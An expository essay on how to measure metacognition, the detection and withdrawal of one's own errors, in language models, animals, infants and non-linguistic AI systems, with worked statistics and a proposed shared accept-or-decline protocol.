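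Other parts of a system can do the monitoring for the model. Suppose a model keeps every answer, but the software around it asks each question five times and withdraws any answer that varies. The system could have a positive withdraw delta while the model's own is zero. The system's score is what matters to a customer, but a researcher who wants to know whether a language model can monitor itself has to test the model without the extra software.

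### Too few errors

A very accurate system, perhaps one with a search tool, is hard to test for metacognition because it makes so few errors. If a model withdraws its wrong answers at a true rate of *p* and gives *n* wrong answers, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If the true rate is 60%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 wrong answers and 22 points with five.

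In Cacioli's battery, for example, GLM-5's accuracy on the social cognition task implies five wrong answers out of 116. Its withdraw delta of 59.1 points means that it withdrew three of those five and one of its 111 right answers. A different decision on one wrong answer would have changed the delta by 20 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's 93-point delta in executive functions depends on the two errors mentioned earlier, both of which it withdrew. A model that had a 50% chance of withdrawing each wrong answer would withdraw both in one test out of four. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 88 questions correctly, so its delta there is undefined.

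A fixed benchmark therefore becomes less precise as models improve. The table shows the standard error for a benchmark of 500 questions if the true withdrawal rate for wrong answers stays at 60%.

| Accuracy | Wrong answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 100 | 4.9 |
| 94% | 30 | 8.9 |
| 99% | 5 | 21.9 |

A model with 99% accuracy would need to answer 3,000 questions to produce 30 wrong answers. If the answer key is also wrong on 1% of the questions, all of the model's answers marked wrong could be correct. A model that rightly kept those answers would then appear unable to detect its own mistakes.

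Researchers can avoid this by giving each model questions near the limit of its ability. Animal researchers already do something similar. Hampton, for example, lengthened the wait until his monkeys made enough errors. For a language model, experimenters could add digits to a multiplication problem.

Questions near a strong model's limit may be far too hard for people, so on a shared test one group may make too few errors or give too few correct answers to measure its metacognition. If people and models take different tests, researchers have to show that the scores are comparable, which again raises the problem of measurement invariance.

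### Training on the test

Developers can also train models on the skill that a metacognition test measures. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of the gain may come from a change of method, because the untrained models stated their predictions in words, while the experimenters read the trained models' predictions from their activations.

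Yax and colleagues wanted to know what the models had learned. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability a model gave to the correct option. They also measured output consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong:

1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities and *M* is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 1%, but its output consistency is 0.88.

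On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its chances of being right on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the training and test questions were much more alike, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. But when Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, the models' predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

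Yax and colleagues conclude that a model learns its track record on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer could. They call this "implicit contamination". On unfamiliar questions, the model relies on how consistent its own answers are. This is closer to metacognitive monitoring, though the model can't use it to detect errors it makes consistently. Training one model to predict another's consistency would show how much of this monitoring requires privileged access.

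People may rely on something similar. A 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, cited by Yax and colleagues, found that people's confidence in what they perceive followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. This is some reason to think that confidence has a similar basis in people and models, although the two studies defined consistency differently.

The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so they learned to predict the accuracy of the original versions from before this training. It is therefore debatable whether they were monitoring themselves.

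#### Training on two prompts

Park and colleagues trained models to report whether they knew an answer without losing the ability to answer questions. They asked each trivia question and the question about whether the model knew the answer in separate prompts, so the model couldn't base its report on the answer it had just written. Then they made copies of the model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy, and moved the original's weights towards those of the better copies. A copy earned one point for a right answer and one for correctly reporting whether it knew the answer. If only the reports had earned points, a model could have got full points by answering every question wrongly and always saying that it didn't know.

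Across five open-weight models, type 2 d' rose from a range of 0.04 to 0.64 to a range of 0.89 to 1.02. Qwen2.5 3B finished highest at 1.02, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95) and GPT-5.2 (0.94). Qwen's accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, which makes its gain in type 2 d' harder to interpret.

Qwen2.5 1.5B provides better evidence, because its accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Before training, it claimed to know 58% of the answers it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 58% and 23%. It had become much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and higher accuracy can't explain the change.

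Park and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other question sets, other languages and fictional facts that the models had learned separately. This suggests that the models had learned more than how often they answer correctly on different trivia topics.

The trained models may have learned to report how consistent their outputs are, which also transferred to new subjects in the experiments by Yax and colleagues. That would still be better metacognition, since the models would be using information about their own state, but they would remain unable to spot their most consistent errors. Researchers could check this by looking at questions to which a trained model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

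A higher score after training is therefore good evidence of better metacognition only if it holds on questions unlike those used in training. Even then, training can change what the score measures. A trained model and an untrained one could have the same type 2 d' while one relies on its track record and the other on how settled its answers are. So measurement invariance can fail between two versions of a model, as well as between a model and a person.

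### What a new benchmark would solve

A benchmark designed for AI could reduce all of these problems, but it would inherit most of them in some form.

| Problem | What a new benchmark can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Use choices such as keep or withdraw | Models may prefer one option whatever the question |
| Different questions are hard for people and models | Choose questions by how hard models find them | Scores are harder to compare with people's |
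| Choice of subject | Fix the prompt, settings and tools | One model still isn't a sample of models |
| Too few errors | Add harder questions | Precision falls again as models improve |
| Training on the test | Use questions unlike those in training | Developers can train on the new format once it is public |

Only the problem with numerical scales disappears completely. A benchmark that never compares models with people can ignore invariance between the two, but its scores must still mean the same thing for every model. Otherwise a leaderboard could give the same rank to a model that monitors its answers, one that has learned which topics it is bad at, and one whose software checks its answers for it.

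## Comparing systems that use language with systems that do not

A leaderboard for metacognition might also have to include systems that can't describe themselves. An experimenter can ask a language model how sure it is of an answer, but that question is useless with a monkey, a one-year-old child, or a program that plays Go or classifies images. A test for all of them has to work without words, at least in the response. The subjects also differ in other ways that could affect their scores.

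### Four differences between subjects

If a language model does better than a monkey on a test of metacognition, three differences could explain the result even if the two monitor themselves equally well.

One difference is the response format. A model that rates its confidence from 0 to 100 can report finer differences in confidence than a monkey that can only accept or decline a trial.

Subjects also differ in how they learn the task. A language model reads a paragraph of instructions, while an animal may need hundreds of rewarded trials. Smith recalls in *Inaugurating the Study of Animal Metacognition* that even finding a dolphin's hearing threshold took many trials. An animal that fails may be unsure of its answer but not have learned what the extra button does.

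Subjects also differ in their previous exposure to such tests. A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of them, and a laboratory monkey may have taken part in similar experiments.

A fourth difference is that experimenters can read different internal signals in different subjects. This changes how much they can find out about the cause of the behaviour, but it can't affect the scores.

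| | Usual response | How it learns the task | Earlier knowledge of such tests | Signals experimenters can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Words, numbers or a choice | Written instructions | Research in its training data | All activations if the weights are open |
| Image classifier | A category | Training on labelled images | None | All activations if the weights are open |
| Monkey | Touching a screen or moving a joystick | Many rewarded trials | Earlier experiments at most | Activity of some neurons |
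| Infant | Pointing, searching or looking | A few demonstrations | None | Electrical activity at the scalp |

Experimenters can remove some of these differences by limiting a language model to two responses, or by showing it a series of trials and outcomes instead of explaining the rules. But they can't remove what the model learned from its training text.

### People and animals on the same task

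Psychologists have given people and animals the same wordless tests since the 1990s. *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology* (Smith, 2003) describes one in which seven people and two rhesus monkeys used a joystick to classify a box of dots on a screen. A box with exactly 2,950 lit pixels was "dense", and any box with fewer was "sparse". Moving the cursor to a star replaced the trial with one that the subject was certain to win. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that many boxes were close to the limit of what the subject could distinguish.

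Both species used the star most at the densities where they were equally likely to answer "dense" or "sparse". The people said they chose it when they couldn't tell. Smith calls this one of the closest matches between human and animal performance in the research literature.

The results match in shape. Before comparing the subjects, Smith shifted each one's results so that the hardest point fell at about 2,700 pixels. The graphs therefore show where subjects declined trials relative to their own limits, regardless of how well they could judge density. A comparison between a monkey and an AI system needs the same adjustment.

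*The uncertain response in humans and animals* (Smith, Shields and colleagues, 1997) reports that, in another version of the experiment, one person rarely escaped from difficult trials and did so at the wrong times. Monkeys varied in much the same way. This is not enough to conclude that the person was unable to feel unsure, so a failure by one monkey or one AI model deserves the same caution.

Humans and monkeys also learned some of these tasks differently. In the memory test with lists of shapes, the experimenters told ten people to use the "uncertain" response when they could not remember, while monkeys had to learn when to use it from rewards and timeouts. Both used it most often on the items they remembered worst. This suggests that instruction and training can lead to similar behaviour, which is encouraging for a shared test.

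Similar behaviour may have different causes. Smith created 226,981 simulated subjects, each with two cut-offs on a scale of memory strength. A simulated subject answered "not there" if the memory was weaker than the lower cut-off, "there" if it was stronger than the upper one, and "uncertain" if it fell between them. The best match came within about three percentage points, on average, of the results of a monkey called Baker. Smith points out that the model could equally describe an automatic reaction or a conscious decision. He compares this to a toaster and a French chef, which can both produce the best possible result by completely different means.

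Researchers disagree about how much the matching results show. *Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals* claims a strong correspondence between the human and animal abilities, while Wilkins, Cardaciotto and Platek reply that the parallel with human thought may be unwarranted. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* reports on people who did both a betting task designed for monkeys and an ordinary confidence-rating task. If people can bet well without metacognition, monkeys may be able to as well. The matching results therefore show that one format can work for both species, but they can't establish that both use the same process.

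### Infants and young children

Infants are a useful test of the wordless approach because they will later be able to talk about their own uncertainty. *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) tested 80 infants aged 20 months with a memory task adapted from one for rhesus monkeys. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to a box. Half the infants had learned that they could ask a parent for help instead.

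The infants who could ask for help pointed to the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. They gave about as many right answers as the others but fewer wrong ones, so they seem to have asked for help mostly when they would otherwise have made a mistake. They also asked more often after longer delays and when they hadn't seen where the toy went.

These infants had at most two trials at each level of difficulty. That leaves little room for the gradual learning from rewards that complicates animal experiments, but it also makes it impossible to score an individual infant reliably. Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask for help never did, perhaps because they felt sure of their answers or did not understand the option.

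Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, used a response that needs even less teaching. They adapted the waiting test for rats by letting 18-month-olds search for a toy in the box they had chosen, while keeping the toy out of reach. Infants searched longer when they had chosen correctly. The area under the type 2 curve, calculated from these search times, was above chance. Psychologists use the same kind of score for adults' confidence ratings.

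The infants may simply have searched longer when they remembered the toy better, without judging their choice. Goupil and Kouider argue that search times would then have fallen steadily as the delay increased, but they found no clear effect of delay on its own. Search times differed between right and wrong choices only after the shortest delay, when infants chose better than chance. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation, but a test of 29 infants with eight trials each could easily miss a modest effect of delay.

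In another experiment with 12-month-olds, Goupil and Kouider recorded electrical activity at the scalp. A signal that follows errors in adults was larger after infants looked to the wrong side for a face, provided the face had appeared for long enough to see. The signal peaked after about 400 milliseconds in infants, compared with about 100 in adults. Goupil and Kouider couldn't determine how it related to the infants' persistence. Still, it links infants and adults without relying on words or a shared task.

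Systems with and without language don't always perform equally well on the same task. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* (Beran, Decker and colleagues, 2012), children of about four and a half gave blue presents to one cartoon mouse and pink presents to another, or could give a present to a helper if they were unsure. The 17 children in the analysis asked for help most with colours near the middle of the blue-to-pink range, as adults and monkeys do in similar tests. But they asked across about the middle third of the range, including colours they could have classified themselves, so they performed less efficiently than adults and monkeys usually do.

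The experimenters had also explained the game in words, including what the helper was for, so the test used language even though the response was wordless. A test also uses language when a language model reads a page of rules and replies with a single letter.

### What primate studies suggest for other systems

In *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could*, Englund and Beran apply the animal research to François Kammerer and Keith Frankish's broad definition of introspection. The definition requires a process that concerns the system's current mental states, represents them, and provides information the system can use to control its behaviour. Englund and Beran think primates meet the conditions about current states and control, but are agnostic about representation.

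Some of their evidence for control comes from an experiment in which monkeys collected tokens for correct answers. A wrong answer lost all the tokens, but a monkey could exchange them for food at any time, even with a new stimulus already on the screen. Suppose it has *n* tokens and will exchange them straight after this trial if it answers. Exchanging them now is worth *n*, and answering is worth *n* + 1 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. It should answer only if

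*p* > *n* / (*n* + 1).

The threshold is 50% with one token and 83% with five. The monkeys became more cautious as they collected more tokens, exchanging them over a wider range of difficult stimuli, so they took account of both the difficulty and the stakes. Carruthers could still say they were judging the risk of a trial and not their own state of mind.

In another experiment, chimpanzees answered on a computer but had to collect any food from a dispenser elsewhere. If they weren't there when the food dropped, they lost it. They were more likely to set off before learning the result when they had answered correctly. Subias and colleagues note that such tests need little training but may give experimenters less precision and control than computer tasks.

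Englund and Beran find some of their strongest evidence in a test of self-control. Food piled up while chimpanzees waited, but the supply stopped as soon as they took any. Three of the four were more likely to play with toys during the wait when they could reach the food than when they couldn't, which suggests that they were distracting themselves from temptation. This test would be hard to transfer to an AI system, which doesn't get hungry, but the out-of-reach condition is a good model for a control because it keeps the same food and toys and removes only the need for self-control.

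For studying other systems, Englund and Beran recommend starting with the simplest kind of introspection, in which a mental state directly causes something like a feeling of uncertainty. They also recommend comparing each subject with a "minimal mind" that perceives and acts flexibly but can't introspect. Animal researchers have to guess which species qualifies. Pigeons were once a candidate, but later studies have made that less certain. AI researchers can build the comparison system, for example by training a program to decline trials based on the stimulus alone. If that program gets the same score as the system under test, the score isn't evidence of self-monitoring.

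The condition about representation causes more problems. If a subject has to state that it is representing its own mental state, no animal can pass, and neither can an AI system without language, however it works inside. A language model could pass by repeating what people write, so this requirement would favour it for a reason unrelated to monitoring.

### AI systems without language output

An image classifier can decline to classify a picture if its designers add a reject option. The classifier typically gives each category a probability and chooses the most probable one. With a reject option, it gives no answer if the highest probability is below a cut-off. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and declining earns nothing, the best cut-off is 50%, assuming the probabilities are accurate. The classifier would then decline a picture with probabilities of 48%, 30%, 12%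 and 10%.

This is a threshold on a first-order signal. The 48% is a measure of how well the picture fits a category, and the designers set the rule for acting on it. This setup meets a very broad definition of monitoring and control, as a thermostat does, but it doesn't require the classifier to represent its own processing.

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide its probability between the two, so it might give a photograph of a car a 95% probability of being a dog. A confidence cut-off below 95% would accept that answer. A system that also checked whether it had learned to recognise such an object could catch the mistake. But the check might depend only on how unusual the picture is, so catching the mistake wouldn't establish that the system monitors itself.

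Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards, can be given the option to decline a trial. The simplest ones work like the payoff-learning program that reproduced the dolphin's behaviour. Smith, Beran and colleagues warn in *The comparative study of metacognition* that directly rewarding the uncertain response encourages this kind of learning. If an agent has received points for declining hard trials, then its declining them is little evidence of metacognition.

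An agent with a memory is a more interesting case, because the current stimulus doesn't show what the agent has stored. The same is true of an agent that can accept a small penalty to look at something again. If it looks again more often on trials where its memory has failed than on trials where it hasn't, and the delay and stimulus are the same on both, then the delay and stimulus can't explain its choice.

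*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) describes an agent with a separate "meta-cognitive" module. A fast solver proposes a decision with a confidence score. The module then accepts the decision or starts a further assessment, which can bring in a slower solver. The module also uses the system's models of itself and the world. This design has the two levels that Nelson and Narens described, but how much the module monitors the system depends on how the fast solver calculates its confidence. If the confidence is only a past success rate for similar problems, an outsider with the same records could make the same decision.

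Designers can also train a second network to bet on whether the first one is right. Receiving the first network's activations gives the second access to the first one's state, but its bets might still depend only on which pictures are hard. To check, researchers could train another betting network on the pictures alone. They could conclude that the activations contributed something extra only if the network that received them bet more accurately.

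#### Networks that evolved to decline

*Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* (Yamato, Suzuki and Arita, 2022) tested small neural networks with a version of Hampton's memory test for monkeys. On each trial, a network received one of five patterns, such as 00001, then a series of blanks, and then a test of whether it could recognise the pattern. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing. On two-thirds of the trials, the network could decline the test for a reward of 0.3, and on the rest it had to take it.

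Yamato and colleagues copied the most successful networks with random changes for 1,000 generations. Nobody programmed the networks to monitor their memory, but one evolved network behaved much like one of Hampton's two monkeys. It declined tests more often after longer delays and scored better on tests it had chosen to take.

After 40 blanks, for example, it got 36% of the compulsory tests right for the pattern 00001. When it had a choice, it took 27% of the tests and got 83.5% of them right. It would have got only 17.5% of the declined tests right. Its average payoff with a choice was

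0.27 × 0.835 + 0.73 × 0.3 ≈ 0.44,

compared with 0.36 when it had no choice. It declined about 93% of the tests it would have failed and 36% of those it would have passed, a difference of 57 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in Cacioli's battery, averaged 39. The network has at most 16 neurons besides its inputs, so the comparison shows how little a raw score says about the sophistication of the system behind it.

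Yamato and colleagues could inspect every connection to see how the network did it. They distinguish three grades of mechanism:

- The network declines appropriately without mainly relying on particular patterns.
- It also does so by consulting some of what it has stored.
- It also forms a separate representation of the state of its memory and bases its decision on that.

In earlier work by Yamato and colleagues, some networks simply declined patterns that were hard to remember, so they didn't reach even the lowest grade. Others detected a disturbance in their own activity without checking the memory itself. In the 2022 study, one run in ten produced a network that the researchers placed in the highest grade. It stored the pattern in the signs of five connections. One neuron added up the signals from these connections and a sixth input. If the total was negative, the neuron changed other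 connections so that the network declined.

The researchers traced the route from the stored pattern to the decision, which is strong evidence that this network consults its memory. Whether it has a second-order representation is more debatable. Yamato and colleagues describe a simpler network that would behave the same way but, in their view, reach only the middle grade. The distinction depends on whether a change in some connections counts as a representation of the memory's state. Singh and colleagues would probably ask for more evidence.

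The training also gave the network a direct incentive to decline whenever its memory was empty. On some trials, the network saw no pattern, and only declining earned the full reward of 1. Hampton's blank trials were similar, except that the monkeys didn't get the best reward for declining them.

### One protocol for three subjects

The same test could be given to a language model, an image classifier and a monkey, using questions with four possible answers. The subject gains one token for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and keeps what it has if it declines. To earn the most tokens, it should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Because declining earns no tokens, the subject is less likely to decline simply because it has been rewarded for doing so.

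Experimenters would set the difficulty separately for each subject so that it was right 75% of the time when it had to answer. It isn't enough for every question to be equally hard. If the subject always had a 75% chance, it would never gain by declining. The experimenters could instead make two-thirds of the questions easy enough for 95% accuracy and one-third hard enough for 35%:

2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 35% = 75%.

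Researchers could test a monkey on remembering a picture over a short or a long delay, a classifier on labelling slightly or heavily blurred photographs, and a language model on multiplying short or long numbers without writing out its working.

The monkey would learn from rewarded trials, and the classifier would need an extra output for declining, trained with the same payoffs. The language model could read the rules. In a second group of runs, it could see only a list of earlier trials and their outcomes, to test how much the instructions helped. In half of all trials, chosen at random, declining would not be an option.

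#### Calculating the gain

Suppose the monkey may decline any of 300 trials, 200 easy and 100 hard. It answers all the easy ones, getting 190 right and 10 wrong, for a net gain of 180 tokens. It answers 40 of the hard ones, gets half of them right and gains nothing overall. Its total is 180 tokens, or 0.60 per trial. If it had answered every trial, the expected result would have been 225 right and 75 wrong, for 150 tokens, or 0.50 per trial. Being able to decline therefore adds 0.10 tokens per trial.

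The general formula for these payoffs is

gain = *d*(1 − 2*D*),

where *d* is the share of trials declined and *D* is the accuracy the subject would have had on them. The compulsory trials supply *D*. The monkey's accuracy on compulsory hard trials is 35%, so by the formula used earlier for animal tests, it would have got (0.35 − 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 25% of the declined trials right. It declined 60 of the 300 trials, and 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) is again 0.10.

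Now suppose the classifier has learned only to decline heavily blurred photographs. It declines all 100 hard trials and would have got 35% of them right. Its gain is 1/3 × (1 − 0.7), which is also 0.10.

| Hard trials | Monkey | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers avoided by declining | 45 of 65 | 65 of 65 |
| Right answers lost by declining | 15 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Withdraw delta | 26 points | 0 points |
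| Gain per trial over the whole test | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two subjects earn the same amount, but only the monkey can tell which hard trials it is likely to fail. The gain therefore doesn't compare self-monitoring well, though it is a good measure of how useful declining is. The withdraw delta within the hard level is better for comparing self-monitoring, because a cue that only separates hard trials from easy ones can't raise it.

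Estimating that score precisely takes a lot of data. In this example, its standard error would be about 17 points with 100 optional and 100 compulsory hard trials, and between 5 and 6 points with 1,000 of each. Monkeys can complete thousands of trials, but infants can't. Experimenters could ask a language model the same questions with and without the option to decline, as in the Delegate Game.

#### Moving to a new task

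In the last stage, each subject would do a new task without feedback. The monkey might switch from remembering pictures to judging the density of dots, and the language model from multiplication to factual questions. The classifier would need training to recognise new categories, but the experimenters would leave its mechanism for declining unchanged. Each task would again have an easy and a hard level.

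A subject that had only memorised which stimuli earn little reward couldn't use that knowledge here. Success would therefore be better evidence of metacognition than a high score on the original task, but it wouldn't rule out a threshold on a first-order signal. A classifier that declines whenever its highest probability is below 50% could succeed with any set of categories, provided the probabilities remained accurate. A language model might also use what it had read about which facts people find difficult.

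The protocol makes some comparisons fair and leaves others unfair.

| Comparison | Fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | No | The experimenters set it |
| Number of trials declined | No | It depends on caution and on how much a token matters to the subject |
| Gain from declining | For usefulness only | A subject can earn it by recognising hard stimuli |
| Withdraw delta within a difficulty level | Mostly | It removes the cue of overall difficulty, but caution still affects it |
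| Withdraw delta on the new task | Mostly | The subject has had no feedback on the new stimuli |
| Trials needed to learn the rules | No | Only the language model can read them |

To account for differences in caution, experimenters could repeat the test with different penalties. If the subject lost three tokens for an error, for instance, it should answer only when its chance of being right was above 75%. Hit rates and false-alarm rates from several penalties would give a curve like the one psychologists draw from confidence ratings. Subjects with the same sensitivity would lie on the same curve, even if some were more cautious than others.

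Matching the numerical payoffs would still not make the incentives identical. A monkey exchanges tokens for food, training adjusts a classifier to score more points, and a language model follows an instruction to collect points.

### What a wordless test leaves out

A critic could object that this protocol limits a language model to the responses a monkey can give. A model can give a graded rating, say which step of a calculation it doubts, or explain that it can't answer because the question is ambiguous, but a single button for declining records all these responses the same way.

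The lack of verbal reports affects even basic measurements. Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand*, argue that animal research hasn't separated monitoring from control well enough. A subject that answers a hard question may have felt sure, or may have felt unsure and taken the risk. Their procedure for humans distinguishes the two with a confidence rating. A test without language can partly make up for the missing rating by using graded measures, such as search times in infants, or several different penalties for wrong answers.

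But verbal tests can also underestimate a subject's metacognition. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children’s Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, varied whether three- and four-year-olds knew what was in a box. The children tended to judge their own ignorance accurately when deciding whether to inform another person about the contents, but they tended to overestimate their knowledge when asked what they knew. The wording of the question may explain part of this gap. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* argues that three-year-olds can judge their own knowledge in words if asked in the right way, and one of its experiments used the simple question "Do you know which animal it is?"

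Language models can show a similar gap between what they say and what they do. In Ackerman's experiments, their decisions to delegate were mostly more closely related to their internal uncertainty than their confidence ratings were. A test that used only words would have missed some of what the models could do. Verbal reports are still needed to show whether a model can tell a user about its doubts.

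Researchers can avoid the choice by reporting two scores. A shared score, based on the accept-or-decline protocol, would cover every subject. A language score, based on confidence ratings and explanations of what the subject is unsure about, would cover only subjects that can use words. For people and language models, comparing the two scores would show whether what they say agrees with what they do.

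Averaging the shared and language scores would undo the benefit of reporting them separately. Suppose a classifier and a language model both score 60 out of 100 on the shared part, and the language model scores 20 on the language part. If the classifier gets zero for the language part, which it can't take, its average is 30 and the language model's is 40, although they did equally well on the only part they both took. If the classifier's average includes only the shared part, it stays at 60, and the language model ranks lower only because it took an extra part. The language score should therefore be left blank for the classifier, and any ranking that includes both systems should use only the shared score.
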